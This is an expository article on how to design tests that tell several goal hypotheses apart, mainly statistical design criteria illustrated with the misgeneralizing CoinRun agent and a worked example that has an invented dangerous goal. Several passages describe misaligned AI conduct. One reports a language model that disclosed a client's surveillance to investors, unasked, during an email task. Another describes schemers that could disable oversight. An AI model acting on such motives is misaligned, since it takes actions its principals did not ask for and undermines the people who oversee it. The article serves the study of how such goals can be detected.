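# Choosing tests to tell many goal hypotheses apart: averaged and max-min design criteria

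## Many goals that fit the same behavior, and how a test plan is described

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose experiments so that a limited number of measurements settles as much as possible. In one standard problem, called model discrimination, several models fit the existing data, and the experimenter wants new data that will show which one is right. Developers of AI agents face a version of this problem when they train an agent towards some goal and it behaves well, but two or more different goals would have produced exactly that behavior. To find out which goal the agent pursues, they have to test it in new situations where the candidate goals lead to different actions. These tests take time and money, and a situation that separates one pair of goals is often useless for another pair, so the developers have to decide how to divide a budget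 among the tests. Statisticians have several criteria for making that decision, and these can lead to very different choices, especially when two of the candidate goals are nearly the same or when one of them is improbable but dangerous.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun, a simple platform game, is the standard example of behavior that fits more than one goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game as a testbed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that simply heads right do equally well on these levels.

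Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were placed.

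*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines exactly what was wrong with the original training levels. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every training distribution, both goals have the same optimal policies (rules that assign actions to situations). Adding more levels of the same sort therefore doesn't help tell the goals apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides game levels into distinguishing and non-distinguishing ones. In two of its three environments, every training method produced high scores on the non-distinguishing levels, so a high score on those levels was no evidence that the agent had the right goal.

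Whether a level can tell goals apart depends on which goals are being compared. An agent that runs past the coin isn't seeking the coin, but it may be heading right or seeking the wall at the end of the level. The wall was a serious candidate because the critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of it. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall".

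Results are rarely that clear. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the standard agent's rate alone doesn't show that it seeks coins. The paper suggests that the difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. If a perfect coin-seeker would collect the coin every time, one collected coin would be only 1.8 times as probable for the coin-seeker as for the baseline agent (1 divided by 0.555), which is weak evidence that an agent is a perfect coin-seeker. A missed coin would be much stronger evidence that it isn't.

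### An email with five possible motives

Language models raise the same problem in a messier form. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company based in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil and target a population. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. From the model's written reasoning, Aditya and Gerson drew up five motives that could each explain the disclosure: a legal duty, protection of the investors, protection of the company, an ethical objection to the surveillance, and a belief that the instructions called for disclosure. All five predict disclosure in the original scenario, so it cannot distinguish between them. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) makes the same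 criticism of safety evaluations more generally, because the rate of a harmful behavior shows how often it occurs but not why.

Aditya and Gerson then edited the scenario. Without the ethically charged content, the rate fell to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. When they changed the recipient of the email but held the content constant, the rate was 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. If the motive were purely ethical, these rates should be more even, and if it were a wish for public accountability, the reporter's rate should not be so far below the board's. Aditya and Gerson concluded that ethics was the largest single driver and that the recipient's financial stake also mattered.

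Treating motives as rival hypotheses has two complications. The first is that motives can mix. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden did not change the original rate, but after several other factors were removed, the same move lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. A mixture can still be compared as another hypothesis if someone works out what it predicts. The second complication is that an edit may change more than the investigator intended, as Aditya and Gerson caution about their own method. Even so, changing the environment remains the main check available. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the same project, argues that concerning behavior alone cannot establish misalignment, since confusion may produce the same action. Its protocol is to collect hypotheses from the model's reasoning and then test them by changing the environment.

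### What a goal hypothesis has to supply

A *goal hypothesis* is a candidate account of what an agent pursues that is precise enough to predict its behavior in a test. "The model cares about people" is too vague to qualify. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge explanations of model behavior by this standard in *Would this change your answer?* In one of their cases, a model misdescribed the output range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. This explanation predicts a result not yet observed, that neutral names should remove the error. When the names were neutral, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

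A goal usually predicts nothing on its own, so a usable hypothesis also includes assumptions about what the agent believes and can do. For example, an agent that wants the coin but recognizes it only at the end wall will behave just like an agent that wants to reach the end of the level. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that both the goals and the beliefs of language models are uncertain, so behavior badly underdetermines them, and several combinations may give identical predictions.

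It also needs an account of how much the behavior will vary. Langosco and colleagues write a goal as a probability distribution over trajectories (the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through). They mention a popular choice that makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, though the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Robotics researchers do something similar when the unknown goal belongs to a human user. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples candidate rewards, computes the best route under each, and models the user's choice between two routes with the same exponential rule. It then alters the environment, for instance by turning grass into gravel, to find scenes where the best routes differ. By contrast, in the setup of *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), comparing two robot trajectories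 that match on every feature the user is attending to yields no information.

### Tests, designs and nats

From here on, a *test* is a situation the experimenter puts the agent in, and the *score* is the agent's response recorded as a number. Scores vary between runs of the same test, and this variation is the *noise*. The calculations below assume that the noise is normal (bell-shaped), independent from run to run, and equally large for every test and hypothesis, and they measure scores in units that make the noise variance 1. For example, if a test consists of 30 responses, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, and the behavior occurs about half the time, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so one unit of score is about 9 points. The normal approximation is poor near 0% or 100%, where a real plan would need the exact probabilities.

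A *design* is a division of the test budget among the available tests, expressed as shares that sum to one. Each hypothesis also has a *prior probability*, which is its probability given everything known before the new tests. Choosing these priors is a weak point of the approach because, as Langosco and colleagues note, a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

The *separation* of two hypotheses under a design is the average squared difference between their predicted scores, in units of the noise variance. If $m_i(t)$ is the score that hypothesis $i$ predicts in test $t$, and $w_t$ is the share of the budget for that test, the separation is

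$$\Delta_{ij}(w) = \sum_t w_t\,\bigl(m_i(t) - m_j(t)\bigr)^2 .$$

The squared difference is a long-established and sensible measure for fully specified models with normal noise. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, use it to choose experiments on cell growth. In one of their models, cells divide quickly and sometimes die, while in the other, cells divide more slowly and never die. The two growth curves coincide exactly under the chosen parameters. Lowering the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth levels off, makes the curves differ, but a toxin that raises the death rate leaves them identical at any dose.

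Separation translates directly into evidence. By Bayes's rule, a test result multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that result. A *nat* is the unit for the natural logarithm of this factor: one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and a tenfold change is 2.3 nats. Suppose hypothesis $i$ is true, write $d$ for the difference $m_i(t) - m_j(t)$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the noise, so that the observed score is $y = m_i(t) + \varepsilon$. The log of the factor in favor of $i$ is

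$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(y - m_j(t)\bigr)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(y - m_i(t)\bigr)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 + d\,\varepsilon .$$

The noise averages to zero, so one test yields on average half the squared difference between the predictions, in nats. A plan of $n$ tests yields $n\Delta_{ij}(w)/2$ on average. The term $d\,\varepsilon$ is random variation, and when $d$ is small it is much larger than the average in any single run.

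All this concerns one pair of hypotheses, but $k$ hypotheses form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four hypotheses, 45 for ten, and 4,950 for a hundred. Statisticians have refined the comparison of pairs, using T-optimality for rivals with adjustable parameters and the Box–Hill criterion for rivals weighted by their probabilities. But a single budget of tests has to cover every pair.

The pairs also differ in their *stakes*, the loss from acting on one hypothesis when the other is true. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about how training selects for motives, describes three families of AI that could behave identically in training. Fitness-seekers want reward or influence for its own sake, schemers want influence as a means to some long-term goal, and kludges have a patchwork of motives that happened to score well. An earlier post, Redwood Research's *The behavioral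 selection model*, observes that the same argument supports each such hypothesis, which is that an AI with that motive would do well under training. In deployment they could behave very differently. A schemer may try to disable oversight, which a kludge is unlikely to do competently. Treating a schemer as a kludge could therefore be disastrous, while the opposite mistake leads to some unnecessary caution. The separation and the number of nats don't depend on these losses.

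### The running example

The following example has four goal hypotheses and three tests. Its numbers are made up and simple enough to check by hand.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Predicted score in test A | Predicted score in test B | Predicted score in test C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| G1, the intended goal | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G2, a close and harmless variant | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
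| G3, a plainly different harmless proxy | 0.099 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| G4, a dangerous goal | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Squaring the differences gives the separation that each pair would get if the whole budget went to one test.

| Pair | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| G1–G2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| G1–G3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| G1–G4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| G2–G3 | 9 | 0.04 | 0 |
| G2–G4 | 0 | 0.04 | 4 |
| G3–G4 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

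For a mixed design, a pair's separation is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by that test's share. With shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three tests, G1 and G2 have separation $0.04b$, G1 and G3 have $9a$, and G1 and G4 have $4c$. Each of the other three rows is the sum of two of these terms, so the smallest separation always occurs in a pair with G1.

On average, one run of test A yields 4.5 nats for G1 against G3, one run of test C yields 2 nats for G1 against G4, and one run of test B yields 0.02 nats for G1 against G2. It takes a hundred runs of B to yield as many nats as one run of C. A single score from B lands closer to the wrong prediction 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 16% for C and 7% for A.

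Consider thirty tests, ten of each kind. If G1 is true, the plan yields 45 nats on average against G3 and 20 nats against G4. The prior odds between G1 and G4 are 600 to 1, and had G4 been the true goal, 6.4 nats would have been enough to bring them level, so ten runs of C are plenty in either direction. Against G2 the same plan yields 0.2 nats, which moves the odds from 2 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. Getting 20 nats there would take a thousand runs of test B. (If G2 predicted 0 in test B as well, no number of runs would do it.)

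G1, G2 and G3 are all harmless, so confusing them with one another would do little harm, and confusing G1 with G2 would do almost none. Deploying an agent with goal G4 in the belief that it has goal G1 could do great harm. A sensible plan would presumably spend a little of the budget on A, a fair amount on C and not much on B, but some criteria lead to different plans. A criterion *stalls* if it spends nearly the whole budget on a pair that the budget cannot separate. It *neglects* a hypothesis if it gives that hypothesis few or no tests, or gives them very late, because its probability is low. The example will show which criteria stall on G1 against G2 and which neglect G4.

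## Scores made for comparing two hypotheses

The separation defined above assumes that each goal hypothesis predicts one exact score in every test, but real hypotheses are usually less exact. Someone may suspect that an agent responds to money without knowing how strongly, and can then choose the strength that best fits the results. A test helps only if the two hypotheses' predictions still differ after that adjustment. In 1975, the statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov introduced *T-optimality*, a criterion for choosing tests that takes the adjustment into account.

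### Refitting the rival

The experimenter takes one hypothesis, $i$, as true and fixes its parameters. The rival, $j$, keeps adjustable parameters $\theta$. The T-value of a design $w$ is

$$T_{ij}(w) = \min_{\theta} \sum_t w_t\,\bigl(m_i(t) - m_j(t,\theta)\bigr)^2 ,$$

and the T-optimal design is the one with the largest T-value. The inner minimum gives the rival its best chance of imitating hypothesis $i$ under the given design, and only the difference that remains counts. This $\theta$ is not an estimate, because there are no data yet. It is simply the value that brings the rival's predictions closest to those of the hypothesis taken as true.

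According to *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2012), Atkinson and Fedorov's own example compared a constant with a quadratic. Suppose a test has a setting $x$ between −1 and 1, the true scores follow $x^2$, and the rival hypothesis predicts the same score $c$ at every setting. If $c$ were fixed at 0, it would be best to run every test at $x = -1$ or $x = 1$, where the predictions differ by 1. But $c$ is adjustable, and if every test is run there, $c = 1$ fits perfectly and the T-value is 0.

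Now put a share $q$ of the tests at the ends and the rest at $x = 0$. The best-fitting constant is $c = q$, and the remaining squared difference is

$$q(1-q)^2 + (1-q)q^2 = q(1-q) .$$

This is largest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 0.25. So the T-optimal design puts half the tests in the middle and half at the ends, divided between the two ends in any proportion. Equal thirds at −1, 0 and 1 would give 0.222, which is nearly as good. Putting nine tenths at the ends would give only 0.09.

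Settings in between don't help because a T-optimal design uses only settings where the best-fitting rival's error is largest, as Dette and Titoff (2009) prove in general in *Optimal Discrimination Designs*. The best-fitting rival here is the one whose largest error over the whole range is as small as possible. For $x^2$ that rival is the constant 1/2. It misses by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1 and by less everywhere else, so the optimal T-value is the square of 1/2, or 0.25.

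A large T-value makes a wrong rival easier to detect from the results. The experimenter fits the rival to the $n$ observed scores by least squares and adds up the squared errors that remain. If hypothesis $i$ is right and the rival is linear in its parameters, this sum is on average $nT_{ij}$ larger than it would be if the rival were right and only noise remained. No choice of $\theta$ can remove this excess, and a lack-of-fit test checks for it. For nested models, where one is a special case of the other, Dette and Titoff show that the T-optimal design maximizes the power of the likelihood ratio test (its probability of rejecting the wrong model) when the departure from the simpler model is small.

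In the dial example, with 40 runs and a 5% false alarm rate, a test for curvature detects it 89% of the time if 20 runs are in the middle and 20 at the ends, but less than half the time if 4 are in the middle and 36 at the ends. Dette and colleagues simulated a harder case, a straight line against a cubic curve with 48 observations. When the cubic coefficient was 2, the T-optimal design detected the departure from the line in 89.6% of simulations, compared with 63.8% for four equally spaced settings with 12 observations each. When the coefficient was 1, the figures were 30.1% and 21.8%, so even the T-optimal design would need more than 48 observations to detect the smaller departure reliably.

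A T-optimal design can be very good at showing that the simple model is wrong and still leave the experimenter unable to fit the larger one. For the dial, running half the tests at 0 and half at 1 is T-optimal, but two settings can't determine the three coefficients of a general quadratic. Dette and Titoff found that T-optimal designs often have this defect.

### Which hypothesis counts as true

T-optimality treats the two hypotheses differently, as *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination* (Harman and Müller, 2017) points out. If we take the constant as true in the dial example and refit the quadratic instead, no experiment can show that the quadratic family is wrong, because setting the coefficients of $x$ and $x^2$ to zero turns the quadratic into the constant. The T-value is therefore 0 under every design.

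When neither hypothesis contains the other, both T-values can be positive and still differ. Suppose test 1 offers an agent one dollar, test 2 offers two, and each test gets half the testing budget. Under the "proportional" hypothesis, the score rises by $a$ per dollar. Under the "flat" hypothesis, it rises by $b$ whenever any money is on offer.

- Take the proportional hypothesis as true with $a = 1$, so that the scores are 1 and 2. The best flat fit is 1.5, and the T-value is 0.25.
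- Take the flat hypothesis as true with $b = 1$, so that both scores are 1. The best proportional fit has $a = 0.6$ and predicts 0.6 and 1.2, which leaves a T-value of 0.10.

Part of this gap comes from the values chosen for $a$ and $b$, since $b = 1.5$ would have given 0.225 in the second case. But the best designs differ whatever those values are. An even split is optimal if the proportional hypothesis is true, while two thirds of the budget should go to test 1 if the flat one is true. Anyone who uses T-optimality must therefore decide which hypothesis to treat as true, and how strong its effect is, before running the tests meant to distinguish the hypotheses.

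With $k$ hypotheses there are $k(k-1)$ T-values, one for each ordered pair. Braess and Dette (2013), in *Optimal Discriminating Designs for Several Competing Regression Models*, note that when models aren't nested, such as the usual dose-response models for a drug, it is unclear which one to fix as the truth. In some problems, it is clearer which values matter. A line, a quadratic and a cubic give six T-values, but a common strategy uses only two, which compare a true quadratic with a refitted line and a true cubic with a refitted quadratic. In general, Braess and Dette combine the values in a weighted sum and let the experimenter choose the weights.

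The running example has four hypotheses and so twelve T-values, one for each ordered pair. Its hypotheses have no adjustable parameters to refit, so each T-value equals the separation $\Delta_{ij}$. This is the same in both directions, so the twelve values reduce to the six already in the table of pairs.

That symmetry also depends on the noise. Yousefi, Pronzato and colleagues (2022) note in *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* that T-optimality assumes independent normal errors of constant variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected number of nats in favor of the true hypothesis, is more general, and it too has one value for each direction. For example, the CoinRun baseline agent succeeds in 55.5% of levels, and a coin-seeker might succeed in 99%. If the agent being tested is the coin-seeker, each level yields 0.53 nats on average against the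 baseline. If it is the baseline, each level yields an average of 1.37 nats against the coin-seeker, because the baseline often misses, which the coin-seeker hardly ever does. Yousefi and colleagues mention averaging the two directions when nobody knows which model is true.

### The Box–Hill criterion

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, give every model a probability instead of choosing one as true. They consider research in which theory suggests several possible mechanisms and the experimenter recalculates after each experiment to choose the next. Their criterion covered several models from the start, by adding up comparisons between pairs.

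The starting point is *entropy*, a measure of how undecided the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is 0 when one hypothesis is certain and largest when all are equally probable. In the running example it is 0.904 nats. A good test greatly reduces entropy on average.

Let $f_i(y)$ be the probability density of score $y$ under hypothesis $i$, and let $\bar f(y) = \sum_j p_j f_j(y)$ be the density when nobody knows which hypothesis is true. Bayes's rule multiplies $p_i$ by $f_i(y)/\bar f(y)$. The expected fall in entropy is therefore

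$$R = \sum_i p_i\, E_i\!\left[\ln \frac{f_i(y)}{\bar f(y)}\right],$$

where $E_i$ is the average over scores when hypothesis $i$ is true. The sum inside the logarithm makes this hard to calculate, so Box and Hill replaced it with something easier. Because the logarithm curves downward, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs:

$$\ln \bar f(y) \;\ge\; \sum_j p_j \ln f_j(y) .$$

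Putting the smaller quantity in the denominator's place can only increase the result, so

$$R \;\le\; \sum_i \sum_j p_i p_j\, E_i\!\left[\ln \frac{f_i(y)}{f_j(y)}\right].$$

Each expectation on the right compares just two hypotheses. With normal noise of variance 1 it equals half the squared difference between their predictions, as the previous section showed. Every pair appears twice, once in each direction, so the halves add up to a whole and the criterion for test $t$ is

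$$D(t) = \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j \,\bigl(m_i(t) - m_j(t)\bigr)^2 .$$

The full version also covers hypotheses whose predictions are uncertain. Where T-optimality refits the rival, Box and Hill widen its predicted distribution. If $s_i^2$ is the variance of the score under hypothesis $i$, including both noise and uncertainty about parameters, the squared difference in each term becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{s_i^2}{s_j^2} + \frac{s_j^2}{s_i^2} - 2 + (m_i - m_j)^2\left(\frac{1}{s_i^2} + \frac{1}{s_j^2}\right)\right].$$

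A difference in spread alone now adds to the score. Two hypotheses with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4 contribute 1.125 times the product of their probabilities. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018), which describes a software package for choosing such experiments, omits the factor 1/2 from the formula. This doubles all the values but doesn't affect their ranking.

With only two hypotheses, the factor $p_1p_2$ multiplies the value of every test, so it drops out of the comparison. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) observe in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* that the choice is therefore the same whether the odds are even or a thousand to one. The probabilities begin to affect the choice when there are three or more hypotheses.

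### What the criterion gives in the running example

Each test in the running example isolates one hypothesis. The other three all predict a score of 0, so pairs among them contribute nothing. If the isolated hypothesis has probability $p$ and its prediction differs from the others by $d$, its three pairs contribute a total of $d^2p(1-p)$, because the other probabilities add up to $1-p$. The table compares this value with the true expected fall in entropy from one run, found by calculating $R$ directly, and with the expected fall if the test showed for certain whether the isolated hypothesis is true.

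| Test | Isolated hypothesis | $d^2$ | $p(1-p)$ | Box–Hill value | True expected fall | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | G3 | 9 | 0.0892 | 0.803 | 0.234 | 0.323 |
| B | G2 | 0.04 | 0.2100 | 0.0084 | 0.0042 | 0.611 |
| C | G4 | 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.0079 |

For test A, the Box–Hill value is more than twice the entropy the test could remove even if it showed with certainty whether G3 is true. The squared difference between predictions grows without limit as they move apart, but entropy can't fall by more than its starting value. If G3 predicted 6 instead of 3, the value for A would be 3.21 nats, over three times the entropy of the whole problem.

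The Box–Hill criterion overstates the expected drop in entropy by a factor of about 2 for B and C but 3.4 for A, and this difference can change which test is chosen. Suppose G2 predicted 1.9 in test B instead of 0.2. The criterion would still rank A above B, with values of 0.803 and 0.758, although one run of B would lower entropy by 0.272 nats on average and one run of A by only 0.234.

Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximize an upper bound, since a large upper bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity itself is large. They would have expected a lower bound instead. They also warned that a big enough difference in predictions can make the score favor tests of hypotheses that the data have almost ruled out. For example, test C would match test A's value of 0.803 if G4 predicted a score of about 28, even though settling whether G4 is true removes at most 0.0079 nats of uncertainty.

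How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the problem. Meeter and colleagues simulated a search for the one coin in a set whose chance of heads differs from the others'. Flipping a coin only separates the hypothesis that it is the odd one from all the others, so the Box–Hill rule is to flip the coin whose probability of being odd is closest to one half. In one setting with three coins, this rule needed 140 flips on average, while a procedure by Herman Chernoff needed 201. By contrast, Hoffmann, in *Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments*, reports that a popular approximation of the criterion, which overestimates the information in an experiment, was surprisingly inefficient in a large simulation study of regression models, particularly with three or more models. One likely reason for the difference is that the gap between predictions is the same for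 every coin, so no pair of hypotheses is especially easy to tell apart and therefore overrated.

Correcting the bound would still leave test C in last place, however. Its true expected fall in entropy is also the smallest, below even test B's, because entropy doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be.

Olofsson and colleagues relay an objection that the Box–Hill criterion rewards tests in which the models fall into clusters with similar predictions, because such tests separate the clusters but not the models inside them. They add that separating groups well may be more practical than separating many models partially. For goals, whether this is useful depends on which goals share a group. Test A separates G3 from the other three and leaves the dangerous G4 grouped with the intended goal. Test C separates the three harmless goals from G4, which is the division a developer most needs, but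 it has the lowest value of the three tests.

One way around the problem is to compare only two hypotheses at a time. Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, do this for models of light-sensitive proteins. They design a light signal that makes two models' predictions differ as much as possible, keep whichever model predicts the response better, and compare it with the next model. They consider this knockout tournament suitable when there are few models and expect comparing models simultaneously to be more efficient when there are many.

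When the budget is divided in advance, though, every run of B leaves one fewer for A and C. T-optimality gives a value for each ordered pair but no way to weigh one pair against another. Box–Hill weights each pair by the product of its hypotheses' probabilities, but that weighting follows from the decision to measure progress by entropy. Neither criterion settles how much separation between G1 and G2 a developer should give up for more separation between G1 and G4.

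## Averaging the separation over all pairs

The simplest way to cover every pair with one budget is the weighted sum of T-values, which Braess and Dette and others call the $T_P$ criterion:

$$T_P(w) = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\, T_{ij}(w) .$$

The weight $p_{ij}$ applies to the comparison in which hypothesis $i$ is true and hypothesis $j$ is refitted. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The best design has the largest weighted sum. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Guchenko and Melas, 2015) uses the same sum for scores that aren't normally distributed, such as passes and failures, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the squared difference.

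There are four common choices of weights:

- Equal weights treat every comparison alike.
- Products of the two hypotheses' probabilities give the Box–Hill criterion.
- One hypothesis, such as the intended goal, can be compared with all the others, with zero weight on the remaining pairs.
- In a nested chain, like the line, quadratic and cubic above, only neighbors receive a positive weight.

The choice between Box–Hill and a plain sum of squared differences may matter less than it seems. *Sequential experimental design for model discrimination* (Schwaab, Monteiro and Pinto, 2008) cites two studies from the 1970s that found no systematic difference between experiments designed with the two criteria. The two also agree in the running example.

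### Why one test gets the whole budget

When the hypotheses have no parameters to refit, as in the running example, $T_{ij}$ is just the separation $\Delta_{ij}$, and the sum can be rearranged test by test:

$$T_P(w) = \sum_t w_t S_t , \qquad S_t = \sum_{i<j} p_{ij}\,\bigl(m_i(t)-m_j(t)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the pair's total weight in both directions. Each test has a fixed score $S_t$, and the value of a design is the average of these scores, weighted by the budget shares. An average can't exceed the largest score, so whatever the pair weights, putting the whole budget on the highest-scoring test is optimal. A mixture can do equally well only if several tests tie for the highest score.

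| Weights | Score of test A | Score of test B | Score of test C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal for all six pairs | 4.50 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
| Products of the priors, rescaled to sum to one | 2.97 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| G1 against each of the others, equally | 3.00 | 0.013 | 1.33 |

Test A has the highest score in every row. Thirty runs of A yield 135 nats on average for each of the three pairs that include G3 and nothing for the other three, so the odds between the intended goal G1 and the dangerous goal G4 don't change. Giving each test a third of the budget would provide some evidence on all six pairs, but with equal weights it scores only 2.17, less than half as much as A alone.

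Changing the weights doesn't fix this. Suppose the developers start from equal weights and triple those on G1–G4 and G2–G4. Test C now scores slightly more than A (28 to 27, before rescaling), so the entire budget moves to C, which leaves G1, G2 and G3 unseparated. If those two weights are instead 2.875 times their original value, A and C tie, and any mixture of them is optimal. No weights make a balanced mixture the only best design. An experimenter who recalculates after every run can move on from A once G3 is settled, but a plan fixed in advance doesn't allow this.

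### Averaging efficiencies

Test A ranks first partly because G3's predictions are so far from those of the other hypotheses. To stop pairs that include G3 from dominating the average, the experimenter can divide each pair's separation by the largest separation any design could give it. This ratio, the pair's *efficiency*, lies between 0 and 1. Tommasi (2024), in *Optimally discriminating designs*, defines a design's efficiency in the same way, as its value divided by the optimal design's value.

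Dividing each T-value by its largest attainable value matters when those largest values differ widely. *Hybrid algorithms for generating optimal designs for discriminating multiple nonlinear models* compares one true curve with two refitted rivals, and the largest T-value is 0.0011 against the first rival and 0.0057 against the second. The second comparison can therefore contribute about five times as much as the first to a plain average, while both can contribute equally to an average of efficiencies.

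Braess and Dette point out that a weighted mean of efficiencies is still a $T_P$ criterion, with each weight divided by that pair's best value, so the single-test result still applies. With equal weights, the six efficiencies in the running example add up to 3.00 for test A, 2.44 for C and 1.01 for B, so the whole budget again goes to A. A and C each fully separate two pairs that the other can't separate at all. A's higher total comes from G3–G4, where A has an efficiency of 1 and C has 4/9. If G4 predicted a little more than 3 in test C, instead of 2, the whole budget would go to C.

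Efficiencies also don't show how hard a pair is to separate. G1 and G2 have an efficiency of 1 under test B, although B yields only 0.02 nats per run for them. If the developers weight the efficiencies by the products of the priors, this pair has two thirds of the total weight, and the averages are 0.67 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.003 for C. The whole budget then goes to B. Thirty runs yield only 0.6 nats between the intended goal and its harmless variant, so this averaged criterion both stalls on a hard pair and neglects G4. If only the three pairs with G1 count, equally, the average efficiency is $(a+b+c)/3$, which is one third for every design, so the criterion can't rank the designs.

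### When refitting spreads the design

With adjustable parameters, a pair's T-value is concave in the design, because the separation is linear in the design for any fixed parameter values and the T-value is the smallest of these linear functions. The T-value of a mixture of two designs is therefore at least the weighted average of their T-values, and it may be higher than both. In the dial example, any single setting has a T-value of 0, while the even mixture of middle and ends has a T-value of 0.25.

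An *equivalence theorem* gives a simple check of whether a mixture is optimal. First find the parameters that fit each rival best under the proposed design $w$, and call them $\hat\theta_{ij}$. Then compute for every available test

$$\psi(t,w) = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\,\bigl(m_i(t)-m_j(t,\hat\theta_{ij})\bigr)^2 .$$

The design is optimal if and only if no test $t$ has a weighted squared difference $\psi(t,w)$ greater than the design's own value $T_P(w)$.

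This holds because $T_P(w)$ is the average of $\psi$ over the tests in the design. Moving a very small share of the budget to test $t$ changes the design's value at the rate $\psi(t,w)-T_P(w)$, so a test with above-average $\psi$ would improve the design. If there is no such test, no small change helps, and because the criterion is concave, no large change helps either. It also follows that all the tests an optimal design uses have the same $\psi$. This version of the theorem assumes that each rival has a unique best fit. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2018) extends it to cases where several fits tie for best.

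By the same calculation, the efficiency of an imperfect design is at least the design's value divided by the largest $\psi$. This lower bound can be quite pessimistic. In the dial example, it is 50% for the design with equal thirds at −1, 0 and 1, while the true efficiency is 89%.

The theorem certifies only the average, however, and a certified design can leave a pair completely unseparated. One of Braess and Dette's own examples shows this. They take $x^2$ as the true quadratic, to compare with a refitted line, and $x^3$ as the true cubic, to compare with a refitted quadratic. The settings run from −1 to 1 and the two weights are equal. The optimal design puts a quarter of the runs at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. Here

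$$\psi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^6 - x^4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\right),$$

which never exceeds 1/8, the value of the design. But at −1, 0 and 1, $x^3$ is equal to $x$. The refitted quadratic can therefore match the cubic perfectly at every setting in the design, and its T-value is 0. The whole score comes from the other comparison, which has 0.25, the most it could have.

Averaging efficiencies helps here. The T-value for the cubic comparison can be at most 1/16, and once each T-value is divided by its own maximum, the best design puts about 38% of the runs at the two ends and 62% at settings near ±0.43. The efficiencies are 62.5% for the quadratic against the line and 93.75% for the cubic against the quadratic. The division also removes the dependence on the assumed size of the cubic term. With a plain average, Braess and Dette's design moves to four settings if the coefficient of $x^3$ is 4 instead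 of 1. The efficiencies don't change, because a larger coefficient multiplies the T-value and its maximum by the same factor.

### Four dose–response curves

Braess and Dette's main test case comes from drug trials, where the effect of a dose between 0 and 500 might follow one of four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, an Emax curve (which rises quickly and then levels off) or an S-shaped logistic curve. They give equal weight to six comparisons, one for each pair of curves. For each pair, they treat the curve later in this list as true and refit the earlier one.

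The best design they found uses only four doses, with an efficiency of at least 99.9%. Dette, Melas and Guchenko later recomputed it more precisely:

| Dose | Share of the observations |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.255 |
| 78.8 | 0.213 |
| 241.0 | 0.357 |
| 500 | 0.175 |

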